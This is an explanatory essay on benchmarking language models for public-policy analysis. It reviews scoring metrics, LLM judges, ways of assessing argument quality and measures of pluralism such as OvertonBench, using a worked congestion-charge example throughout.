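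RAND's benchmark has a narrower purpose (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*). The team wrote claims about research reports and had models judge whether each claim was faithful to its source. The benchmark uses six categories instead of "true" and "false" to separate problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

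The extra categories help anyone checking a memo. Suppose a consultant reports that traffic fell by 15 per cent in the year after another city introduced a charge, and that a new railway line opened in the same year. "Traffic fell by 25 per cent" contradicts the report. "The charge cut traffic by 15 per cent" goes beyond it, and "shops lost customers" has no support in it. None of the three belongs in a memo, but the last might still be true. Abdurahaman and colleagues also tried to generate claims automatically, but the systems struggled to produce good, complex ones, so people had to rewrite much of the output.

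*Sci2Pol* (2025) has 18 tasks, some multiple-choice and some open-ended, about turning a scientific paper into a policy brief.

### Comparing a written answer with a reference

For written answers, the method of comparing a response with the reference can reverse the results.

Yang and colleagues used two metrics. The first is cosine similarity. A program turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors v₁ and v₂,

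cosine similarity = (v₁ · v₂) ÷ (‖v₁‖ × ‖v₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the score. Identical sentences score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The final score is the average over every pairing of a response sentence with a reference sentence.

With that average, a response can leave out half the reference answer without lowering its score. Suppose the reference consists of two sentences whose similarity to each other is 0.6. A response that copies both produces four pairs, scoring 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, for an average of 0.8. A response that copies only the first sentence produces two pairs, scoring 1 and 0.6, which also average 0.8. Cosine similarity also handles negation badly, since "motorcycles must pay" and "motorcycles need not pay" are about the same subject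 and usually get similar vectors.

Yang and colleagues call the second metric accuracy. An LLM judge, the open-weight model QwQ-32B, checks whether the response's main idea agrees with the reference, whether the reference supports the explanation, and whether the response contains anything invented or absent from the reference. It labels each response "correct" or "incorrect", and accuracy is the share labeled correct.

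The two metrics gave very different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest similarity of the 11 models in the main results, at 0.71, and the lowest accuracy, at 0.40. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy, at 0.77, but a similarity of only 0.65. Across all 11 models, the correlation between the two scores works out at about −0.15, so similarity did not predict accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to some models repeating policy clauses without doing what the question asks. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the ranking matters less now than the disagreement between the metrics.

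The POLIS-Bench judge can fail a response for adding something true. This is sensible when the task is to extract a provision, but it is a drawback for a policy memo, where a relevant fact from outside the document may be the most valuable part. Bao and colleagues let the PolicyBench judges credit correct points that the reference lacks, so the same response could gain marks on PolicyBench and fail on POLIS-Bench.

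The problem is worse for recommendations. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses 110 official reports on British care homes, American foster care and serious incidents involving British children. For each report, two annotators paired the recommendations with the evidence behind them. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3 8B) then wrote their own recommendations based on that evidence.

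Two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L, measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU measures how many short runs of words in the response also appear in the reference, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. With an expert-written prompt and no worked example, the models' average scores on the three sets of reports ranged from 0.008 to 0.023 for BLEU and from 0.19 to 0.23 for ROUGE-L. LLM judges rated the same responses from 1 to 3 for factual alignment with the references, and their average ratings ranged from 1.8 to 2.6.

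Word overlap is low mainly because people can recommend the same thing in different words. For example, "reduce bus fares for low-income residents" and "use the revenue to make public transport cheaper for poorer households" share almost no words. Opposite recommendations can also share nearly all their words, as in "the city should cut bus fares" and "the city should not cut bus fares".

Some of the gap is only a difference of scale, though. The judges scored from 1 to 3, so the lowest possible score was 1, not 0. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 converts their averages to a scale from 0 to 1, where they range from 0.4 to 0.79. The lower end of that range is not impressive, although Edwards and colleagues take the judges' scores as a sign of good quality.

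Five subject experts then rated GPT-4o's recommendations, also from 1 to 3. Without a worked example in the prompt, the recommendations averaged 2.79 to 2.86 for relevance to the evidence, but only 2.46 to 2.55 for agreement with the official recommendation. The experts considered about 60 per cent of them actionable.

One official recommendation helps explain the difference. The evidence, from a review of a child-protection case, is that staff should have explored the family's relationships and that a genogram (a diagram of the family) would have helped. The official recommendation is that a body called SHIELD should prepare a seven-minute briefing on acting on gut feelings and professional curiosity, and refresh its website. No one could have worked that out from the evidence. If a model recommended drawing a genogram in every case, its answer would fit the evidence better than the official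 recommendation does, but would get a low mark for agreeing with it.

Official recommendations are therefore poor answer keys. A grader can mark a recommendation wrong if it relies on something that did not happen, but not just because an agency chose a different remedy.

None of the automatic metrics had a correlation above 0.5 with the experts' ratings of agreement. ROUGE-L gave low scores but still correlated better than two of the three LLM judges, because correlation depends on whether a metric ranks the responses as the experts do, not on how high its scores are. The experts rated nearly everything highly and did not agree closely with one another, so there was little consistent ranking for any metric to match.

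### What a small model learned from 2,500 examples

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on one good graphics card, on their benchmark. They continued its training on 2,500 of the 3,058 items, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 558. Its accuracy on the three tasks rose from 0.51–0.55 to 0.95–0.96, almost 20 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1's.

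The small model probably learned what the reference answers look like from the 2,500 examples, rather than becoming an outstanding policy analyst. The sample answers in the paper support this. On the question about popularising science, the untuned models summarised Article 23 in bullet points. Yang and colleagues say that these summaries preserved the core information but criticise their redundant interpretation. The tuned models stayed close to the article's wording. One of them quoted a sentence about what companies are "encouraged" to do, although the question was about what the law requires, and Yang and colleagues present this as an improvement.

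The data split may also have helped. If each text supplied three questions, a random split would mean that, for about 97 per cent of the test questions, the training set contained at least one other question on the same text. This probably matters less than the style of the answers, because the models receive the relevant text with each question.

Some of the gain is real, because a tuned model that no longer invents data-privacy rules is more useful to a ministry. It might also suit a ministry that wants short, literal answers about its own regulations. But the jump suggests that the original score of 0.53 partly reflected the style of the answers. An evaluator could estimate how much by telling the untuned model to quote the relevant provision and add nothing. If that instruction alone closed most of the gap, the benchmark would mostly be measuring whether a model answers in the expected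 style without being told to.

PolicyBench is a useful comparison because Bao and colleagues kept all questions about the same policy on the same side of the split. They fine-tuned a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the gains were much smaller. Its score on the understanding level rose from 45.7 to 47.0 per cent for Chinese policies and from 42.3 to 42.8 per cent for American ones.

The model's score for memorising American policies did rise, from 23.4 to 35.4 per cent. Bao and colleagues attribute this to domain knowledge, but the training set contained no questions about the policies in the test. Domain knowledge could still explain part of the gain, because some facts recur across policies, such as which agency belongs to which department. The model may also have learned the format, or how to recognise the wrong options, which other language models had written. Its original score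 was below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so it had plenty to learn about the format.

The choice of question writer can affect the score. In a smaller experiment, Bao and colleagues compared questions written by a mixed group of models with questions written by GPT-4o alone. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84 per cent on the mixed set and 49 per cent on the GPT-4o set.

### What the scores say about the models

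Bao and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, at 66.3 per cent. Four experts answered a sample of 120 questions and could consult the policy texts as they did so.

| Level | Models, Chinese policies | Models, American policies | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 42–62% | 46–59% | 82.3% |
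| Understanding | 56–63% | 58–69% | 88.4% |
| Application | 69–80% | 66–77% | 90.1% |

The first two levels in this table consist only of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while the third also has open-ended ones, which earn partial credit and count five times as much. An open-ended response that covers three fifths of the reference points gets 3 out of 5, but the same partial knowledge might get nothing on a multiple-choice question. The table therefore doesn't establish that models are better at applying policies than at understanding them.

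The experts' lead is also hard to interpret. Bao and colleagues explain the weak memorisation scores by how reliably models retrieve facts from their training, which suggests that the models had to answer without the documents. If so, the experts were looking up dates that the models had to remember. Even with the texts, the experts got more than one in six memorisation questions wrong, which is a lot for a lookup task. Faulty answer keys may account for some of these errors, since the experts judged about 4 per cent of the keys to be incorrect.

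As another baseline, twelve university students without policy training each answered 100 questions, with and without the texts. The texts helped them a lot on memorisation questions and hardly at all on understanding questions. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that the understanding questions require reasoning. It could also mean that some of those questions have several defensible answers, in which case reading the policy would not help.

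Bao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between PolicyBench and LegalBench scores and concluded that understanding policy is fundamentally different from applying law. That would matter a great deal for the comparison with other fields, but they used only four models, whose LegalBench scores (78.1 to 81.7 per cent) were too close together to show whether the two abilities are related. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet changes the correlation to about +0.98.

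The systems that Abdurahaman and colleagues tested at RAND put between 48 and 54 per cent of claims in the right category. This is well above the 17 per cent or so expected from guessing if the six categories were equally common, but a checker that mislabels half the claims in a memo is not much use. Although RAND published the result in April 2026, it describes the systems as baseline configurations and recommends trying newer reasoning models, so the figure does not show the limit of what current models can do.

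### What the tests leave unscored

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, proposes asking what someone claims about an AI system, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Yang and colleagues call POLIS-Bench "the first benchmark for policy analysis tasks". It measured whether models could answer questions from a policy text in line with a reference answer, which is part of policy analysis but far from all of it.

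Neither metric can score the argument, normative considerations and value plurality that Yang and colleagues had found missing elsewhere. If a question had two defensible answers and the reference contained only one, cosine similarity would give higher scores to responses that resembled it, and the judge would fail the other answer. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real policy analysis involves more "ambiguity, nuance, and value-sensitive reasoning" than structured questions like theirs can capture.

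Better tests may exist elsewhere. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues searched for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. They derived six criteria from seven established theories of automation and public administration. The tasks should be realistic, specific to the public sector, and linked as they are in real office work, and the benchmark should report overall performance, cost and fairness.

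Their search found 1,312 papers, and a first screening left 640. Of these, 518 concerned agents, 308 were also realistic, 94 also had linked tasks, and 8 also dealt with the public sector. These 8 covered judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, and none reported both cost and fairness.

A language model did most of the sorting, and it was not very reliable on some criteria. Rystrøm and colleagues checked it against 54 papers they labelled by hand. They argue that their finding of zero is safe because the model generally marked criteria as met more often than the human labellers did. It did so for linked tasks and realism, but it classed only 15 per cent of papers as relevant to the public sector, against 24 per cent for the humans, so it may have missed a few. The finding is still believable because only one of the 518 papers reported both cost and fairness.

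Even a benchmark that met all six criteria might not help evaluate analysis of the congestion charge, because none of the criteria concerns competing positions or trade-offs. Rystrøm and colleagues were asking whether governments can safely use agents. Their fairness criterion, for example, requires a system to work equally well for different groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. An agent could meet it and still write a memo that never mentions the care worker who has no bus.

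The sorting test can be applied to the congestion charge to see which questions these benchmarks cover.

| Question | What could show an answer wrong? | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pay under the draft by-law? | The by-law | POLIS-Bench |
| Does the consultant's report support this claim? | The report | RAND's six categories |
| How many low-income households own no car? | A calculation from survey data | Dotter and Shao |
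| How far will traffic fall in the first year? | Traffic counts, if the charge goes ahead | None of these |
| How many people would have taken the bus under the option the council rejected? | Nothing directly | None of these |
| What positions do residents, shopkeepers and drivers take? | Consultation responses, for misreported or missing views | PolicyBench, in small part |
| What does the evidence recommend? | The evidence, for some answers | Edwards and colleagues |
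| Is it fair to charge a care worker who has no bus to take? | Nothing | None of these |
| How much road maintenance should the city give up for cheaper fares? | Nothing | None of these |

A low score on the first few rows is more informative than a high one. If a model cannot work out who pays under the by-law, its memo will be unreliable whatever values it applies, and the council should use a different model. A model with a perfect score on those rows might still leave out the shopkeepers, or treat efficiency as the only thing that matters.

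## Scoring the quality of an argument

A memo that takes a position has to give reasons, and a grader can judge whether those reasons support the position. This is possible even when no document or traffic count could settle the question, such as whether it is fair to charge a care worker who has no bus service. Similarly, pupils in school debates often have to defend a side they did not choose, and a judge who disagrees with that side can still give them the prize.

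### The parts of an argument

Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) divides arguments into parts, four of which are especially useful for scoring. The claim is what the writer wants the reader to accept. The grounds are the facts that support it. The warrant is the general rule that connects the grounds to the claim, and writers often leave it unstated. The rebuttal is a condition under which the claim would not hold.

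Take the sentence "The city should exempt care workers, because most of them start work before the first bus." The claim is that the city should exempt them, and the grounds are the shift times and the bus timetable. The unstated warrant is that people should not have to pay a charge they cannot practically avoid. A rebuttal would be "unless the city runs earlier buses".

A grader can check the grounds against the timetable. The warrant is a value judgement that some graders will reject, but they can still ask whether the claim would follow if they accepted it. This lets a grader mark an argument without marking its conclusion. If the writer states the value or makes it obvious, the grader takes it as given and marks everything else.

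The separation is imperfect because how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad an error would be. Someone who cares most about low-paid workers will want solid evidence before charging them, while someone who cares most about congestion might act on a rough forecast. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating the standard of evidence in the instructions, for example "the evidence makes the claim more likely than not".

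### Fifteen dimensions of quality

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories of argument and combined them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions, made up of three main dimensions, eleven sub-dimensions and overall quality. Researchers use this taxonomy more than any other, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025).

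| Main dimension | What it measures | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Whether the premises support the conclusion | Acceptable premises; relevant premises; sufficient premises |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | Whether the argument persuades its audience | Credibility; emotional appeal; clarity; appropriate language; arrangement |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | Whether the argument helps to resolve the dispute | Acceptable to raise in this debate; helps people towards agreement; deals sufficiently with the other side |

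The same argument can score very differently on the three. A speech about one exhausted care worker may move councillors without showing that any others are exhausted, while a table of shift times may prove that the problem is widespread but persuade nobody.

Three of the researchers marked 320 posts from online debates on each dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders and can treat a gap between 1 and 3 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2:

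α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) report in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* that agreement between the researchers who scored the arguments, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. These figures are low for people who had helped to write the definitions. Agreement was highest on overall quality, perhaps because each researcher formed a general impression first and then chose the separate scores to suit it.

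Asking graders only to choose the better of two arguments does not necessarily make them agree more. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing the same pair of arguments made the same choice 56 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent expected by chance. An LLM judge matched the majority choice 72 per cent of the time, partly because a majority's choices are more stable than one person's. In a fairer test, the researchers removed one person at a time and compared both that person's choices and the judge's with those of the remaining people. The judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did in 84 per cent of comparisons.

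*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses such comparisons to produce scores, with a separate contest for each main dimension. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating chess players and sports teams, gives every argument a strength such that

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

An argument with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. For policy questions, comparing arguments for the same conclusion would be safer, because a grader given one argument for the congestion charge and one against it may simply pick a side.

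The taxonomy needs some changes before it is used on policy memos. "Acceptable premises" should become two criteria, because a grader can check a factual premise but should only ask whether a normative one is stated openly. Emotional appeal probably does not belong in the score. Effectiveness should be reported separately, if at all, since *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) describes strong disagreement about it even among expert annotators.

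### Two arguments about the charge

Suppose a model receives the draft by-law, a survey of care workers and the consultant's report on another city's charge, then writes one argument for each side.

For: "The city should introduce the charge. In another city, traffic fell by 15 per cent in the year after a charge began. The charge cut traffic there by 15 per cent, so it would shorten journeys here as well. Drivers will dislike paying, but the time they save will partly make up for it."

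The argument against the charge reads, "The city should not introduce the charge as drafted. In the survey, 300 of 500 care workers said they drive because no bus runs before their shift. At £5 a day, 220 shifts would cost each of them £1,100 a year. Low-paid people should not have to pay a charge they cannot avoid. An exemption would solve this, but the by-law does not include one."

A grader awards up to 2 points on each of four criteria.

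| Criterion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The facts match the file | 2 | 2 |
| The facts bear on the claim, and any value judgement is clear | 2 | 2 |
| Every step has support, including steps from "after" to "because" | 0 | 2 |
| The argument answers a serious objection | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The argument for the charge loses 2 points because it leaves out the new railway line in the consultant's report. Graders should catch this omission whatever their politics, and those who support the charge have an extra reason to, because opponents will find it.

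Both arguments get only half marks for the objection. The first includes a reply to drivers who dislike paying, but the reply relies on the same causal step. The second covers exemptions but leaves out everyone who would gain from faster traffic.

The scores do not show that the city should drop the charge. Suppose the report also included counts showing that traffic on roads far from the railway had fallen by 10 per cent while traffic in similar cities stayed level. An argument for keeping the charge that used those counts could earn the 2 missing points, and both sides would then score 7.

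### Arguments as graphs

Graders can lose track of which reasons support which claims in longer documents. Formal argumentation frameworks address this by turning the text into a graph, where each argument is a point and arrows show which arguments support or attack others. A formula then calculates how strong each argument remains after the attacks.

One such formula, DF-QuAD, gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. It then combines the strengths of all its supporters into one number, and does the same for its attackers:

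combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)(1 − v₃)…

If the supporters' number S is larger than the attackers' number A, the argument's final strength is base + (1 − base) × (S − A). Otherwise it is base − base × (A − S).

Suppose the claim that a charge would cut traffic starts with a strength of 0.5, and its only support is the argument from the other city, with a strength of 0.8. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If someone then attacks the supporting argument with the objection about the railway, which has a strength of 0.5, that argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the claim falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Readers who disagree with this result can trace it back to the number they dispute.

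*Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (Vasileiou and Derendiaeva, 2026) applies DF-QuAD to 100 extracts from disaster policies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. GPT-5.4 finds the arguments. The system then labels each one "deliberative" (about participation and shared decisions) or "managerial" (about compliance and official authority), mostly by keywords, and uses fixed rules to decide which arguments support or attack each other. For example, an argument that an agency should "educate" the public counts as attacking an argument that the public should share in decisions, because it gives the public a smaller role. Policy documents seldom contradict themselves openly, so a search for direct rebuttals would miss such conflicts.

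Two researchers marked 1,279 arguments and 7,215 relations in the extracts by hand. Vasileiou and Derendiaeva compared the system's output with these markings using F1, which combines the share of the system's findings that were right with the share of the marked items that it found. The system scored 0.91 for finding arguments. Given the hand-marked arguments, it scored 0.73 for finding which were related, 0.66 when it also had to tell support from attack, and 0.58 when it also had to name the exact type of relation. These last three scores fell by 0.30 to 0.38 when the language model identified the relations instead of the rules doing so.

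The comparison somewhat favored the rules. They used the same categories as the annotators' instructions, whereas the language model received only short definitions, without the labels the rules relied on. Vasileiou and Derendiaeva had also refined the rules on documents from FEMA, the American disaster agency, and the test set includes FEMA documents. Even so, the rules scored 0.53 on relation types for the British texts, while the language model scored no higher than 0.22 in any country.

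The system is better suited to mapping an argument than to grading it. Its base score is the average of five marks, one of which is for the strongest modal verb. A strong verb such as "must" earns 1.0 and a weak one 0.5, so replacing "could" with "must" adds 0.1 to the base score. A single contradiction lowers the logic mark from 1.0 to 0.7, which reduces the base score by only 0.06. An overconfident memo that contradicts itself once could therefore outscore a careful, consistent one. The rules also count every argument as support for the document's stated objective, so the system cannot detect when a document undermines its own case. Vasileiou and Derendiaeva tested the arguments, labels and arrows but not the final strengths, and they warn against reading the output as an objective measure of policy quality.

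An evaluator could keep the graph but replace the base scores with, for example, a human grader's marks for how well the file supports each premise.

### When good prose passes for good reasoning

Researchers have also asked experienced readers to judge whole documents. In *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (2024), Safaei and Longo compared government briefing notes written by a machine, by people, and by a machine with people editing afterward. Two panels of retired senior public servants marked the notes with a rubric, and only one panel knew that a machine had written some of them. The unedited machine notes were not useful, although the panels' comments suggested that such notes might help human analysts.

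The result is out of date, since the keywords of Safaei's thesis of the same title include GPT-2, a 2019 model that often became incoherent within a page. The design is still worth copying. The judges had to read each note as a deputy minister would, which gave them a common purpose, and researchers can use the second panel to check whether knowing about the machine changes the marks.

Graders could recognize GPT-2's bad reasoning by its bad prose. Current models write fluently whether or not their reasoning is sound, so graders can no longer use the prose to judge the reasoning.

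Debate speeches are a good test of whether graders can score the quality of an argument. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches of about 600 words on 76 topics. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and the rest came from older automatic systems, including GPT-2 and programs that strung together arguments written by people. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for whether it was "a good opening speech" for its side. The wording is sensible because a rater who opposes a motion can still give a high score to a speech supporting it.

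Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 language models the same instructions. Some agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B, an open-weight model, did slightly better. Larger models' rankings of the speeches also tended to be closer to the average human ranking, though OpenAI's o3 did poorly for its size and reputation. The comparison with the average ranking calls for some caution, because *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling ratings from people who disagree often makes an LLM judge look as good as a human or better.

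The stronger judges gave lower marks than people did, especially to machine-written speeches. Like the human raters, Qwen-72B gave the human debaters about 4, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the raters' average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches. The human raters may also have been too generous to speeches that flowed well but were badly argued. A single mark for the whole speech cannot show which explanation is right.

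Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five language models chosen to judge this test rated them above the human experts' speeches, but no people rated the new speeches. GPT-4.1 wrote in neat paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may have rewarded style. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4.1 reasons better than an expert debater. OpenAI has also replaced that model several times.

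The simplest way to check that a grader is marking reasoning is to break one step in a sound argument while keeping the prose as polished as before. If the reasoning mark does not fall, the grader is marking something else. The evaluator can then rewrite the sound argument clumsily, with the same facts and steps, and see whether the reasoning mark stays the same. It also helps to have someone reduce each response to its claim, grounds, warrant and rebuttal, and have a different grader mark only that outline.

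### Longer arguments get higher marks

Wachsmuth and Werner trained simple programs to predict the marks the three researchers gave the online debate posts, using the 304 posts that all three had accepted as arguments. One program used only measures of length, such as the number of words and sentences. Its predictions of overall quality were wrong by an average of 0.36 points on the scale from 1 to 3. Always guessing the average mark gave an error of 0.45. A program that also used wording, spelling, structure and signs of evidence did no better, with an error of 0.37.

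This does not prove that the graders were biased, because a longer post may contain more evidence. A length limit can prevent length bias but leave no room for deeper reasoning, as in a collection Wachsmuth and Werner mention, whose creators allowed at most 36 words per argument. The argument against the charge in the example above is about twice that long.

To test whether longer responses get higher marks just for their length, the evaluator can pad a response with 200 words that repeat its points without adding a fact, a reasoning step or an answer to an objection. The mark should stay the same, or fall if the rubric rewards concision. If it rises, the evaluator can set a word limit that suits the task, such as 600 words for a briefing note, and compare only responses of similar length.

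### Conclusions that the grader rejects

A grader who thinks the congestion charge is a bad idea may look harder for flaws in an argument for it. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* cites several studies in which people's backgrounds, personalities and values affected which arguments they thought were good. Telling graders to be neutral might help, but it does not show whether they were neutral.

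Swapping the conclusion while keeping the structure does show it. The flawed argument for the charge can be rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion: "The city should not introduce the charge. In another city, shop takings fell by 8 per cent in the year after a charge began. The charge cut takings there by 8 per cent, so it would harm shops here as well. Drivers will welcome faster roads, but they will lose some of that benefit when local shops close." The file for this version includes the fact that a large shopping centre opened outside the other city in the same year. The causal mistake and the steps are the same in both versions, so both deserve the same mark.

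Each grader should see only one of the two versions, because seeing both would reveal the test. Before grading starts, the evaluator also asks the graders whether they support the charge. Suppose supporters give the version for the charge an average of 6 out of 8 and the version against it 4, while opponents do the reverse. With equal numbers on each side, both versions average 5, which hides the bias. The evaluator can measure it by taking the average mark from graders who like the conclusion and subtracting the average from those who dislike it, which gives 2 points here. On a panel made up mostly of supporters, that bias would raise the scores of every memo in favour of the charge.

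LLM judges need the same test, and both twins have to use the same neutral vocabulary. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that changing only contested terms reversed the side that open-weight models supported in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs. The experiment measured the models' own positions rather than their grading, but the result is a good reason not to write "congestion charge" in one twin and "driving tax" in the other.

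The twins should come with a file of invented evidence, because real evidence is rarely equally strong on both sides. If the real evidence on traffic is much stronger than the evidence on shops, an argument about traffic deserves a higher mark, and a grader who gives it one is not biased.

### Stating a view so that its holders accept it

A memo has to state an objection correctly before it can answer it, and the people who hold that view are well placed to judge whether it has. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes a proposal by the economist Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, for testing this. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on which one is not really a liberal. Caplan would pass if the readers could not pick him out.

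*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) turned the idea into a measurement. The researchers recruited 600 people in Britain who held opposing positions on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism. Each wrote three reasons for their own side and three that someone on the other side might give. The researchers removed insults and put everything in the first person, so that "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles". Another 1,200 people then rated how much they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them.

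An imitation met the absolute criterion if people who really held the view chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative criterion if its rating reached the average that those people gave to genuine reasons from their own side, rounded to the nearest point. Between 54 and 71 per cent of imitations met the relative criterion, depending on the group.

The choice of criterion made a large difference for vegans. Only 32 per cent of their imitations of meat-eaters passed the absolute test, but 71 per cent passed the relative one. Non-vegans rated even genuine reasons from other non-vegans only 4.49 on average, which rounds to 4, so a vegan's imitation could pass with "neither agree nor disagree". An evaluator should collect ratings of genuine reasons, as Brand and colleagues did, but should also report the average ratings, because a pass can mean little when genuine reasons are rated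 that low.

Brand and colleagues tested people, not language models. In *Anthropic*, an article for the trade site eWeek, Harvey (2025) reported that the company trains Claude to pass the test. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) studied the imitation of partisans, and its raters found political replies from a specially trained version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, more credible than replies written by people. But a reply can sound like a real partisan and still caricature what most people on that side think.

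To test a model on the congestion charge, an evaluator could ask it for three reasons a shopkeeper might give against the charge. The evaluator would mix these with reasons from real shopkeepers, edit them all to a similar length and style, and have other shopkeepers who oppose the charge rate how much they agree with each one, without knowing its source. Raters should also be asked whether they would use the reason to explain their own opposition, because nearly every shopkeeper would agree with a bland statement such as "local shops matter".

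Brand and colleagues wanted to know whether people understood what the other side actually thinks, including its weaker reasons, so they deliberately did not ask whether the reasons were good. A council may also want the best possible case against the charge, even if no shopkeeper has thought of it. To assess that, the evaluator can also score the same reasons for cogency and keep the two scores separate.

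## Scoring how many of the competing positions an answer represents

A memo can state the shopkeepers' objection to the congestion charge exactly as they would and still leave out the views of drivers, bus passengers and care workers. To detect such omissions, an evaluator needs a list of the positions people hold, a rule for deciding whether the memo represents each one, and a way to turn the results into a score. Researchers call this measuring pluralism, but they use "pluralism" for three different abilities.

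### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the three abilities their names:

- An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer to a question in its response.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks it to, and does so faithfully.
- A distributionally pluralistic model, asked the same question many times, gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

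Sorensen and colleagues call the set of all reasonable answers to a question its Overton window, a term political scientists use for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2026, applies all three ideas to whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented example, 50 per cent of people want a broad expansion, 30 per cent an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent no change. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe all three positions in one answer. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, would follow that priority consistently. A distributional model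 would recommend the broad expansion in about half of its answers and no change in about a fifth.

Each ability suits a different policy task. Councillors who want to know what they will hear at a public meeting need the Overton kind. An analyst whose client has a stated aim needs the steerable kind, and so does a shopkeepers' association that wants help with its consultation response. The distributional kind could help a city try out a survey before paying for real respondents, but it would be a bad way to give advice, because a councillor who asked once might get the least popular position and no sign that others existed.

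Steerable and distributional models can also mislead in ways a simple test would miss. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model asked to speak for a broadly defined group may produce a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can match a population's overall views while being wrong about the groups within it. Suppose there are equal numbers of bus passengers and drivers, and 80 per cent of passengers and 20 per cent of drivers support the charge. A model that reverses these figures will still correctly predict 50 per cent support overall.

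### From a list of views to a score

The most thorough attempt to measure the Overton kind is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. For a single question, they define

coverage = (number of views in the Overton window that the response represents) ÷ (number of views in the Overton window)

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so the maximum is 1. Every view counts equally, however few people hold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a weighted version:

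weighted coverage = sum of the shares of people who hold each view that the response represents

The researchers found six distinct views on one question, whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them. The first, held by about 61 per cent of participants, wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. The second, held by about 5 per cent, accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights. The model's coverage was 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, and its coverage weighted by the share of participants holding each view was about 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66.

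The two versions can give very different impressions of the same answers. On climate policy, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 each represented one view out of four, so both had a coverage of 0.25. But 80 per cent of participants held the view that o4-mini represented, and only 5 per cent held the one that DeepSeek R1 represented.

To find out which views exist, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of the 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant did three things:

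1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 in reply to "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements, mostly by other participants.

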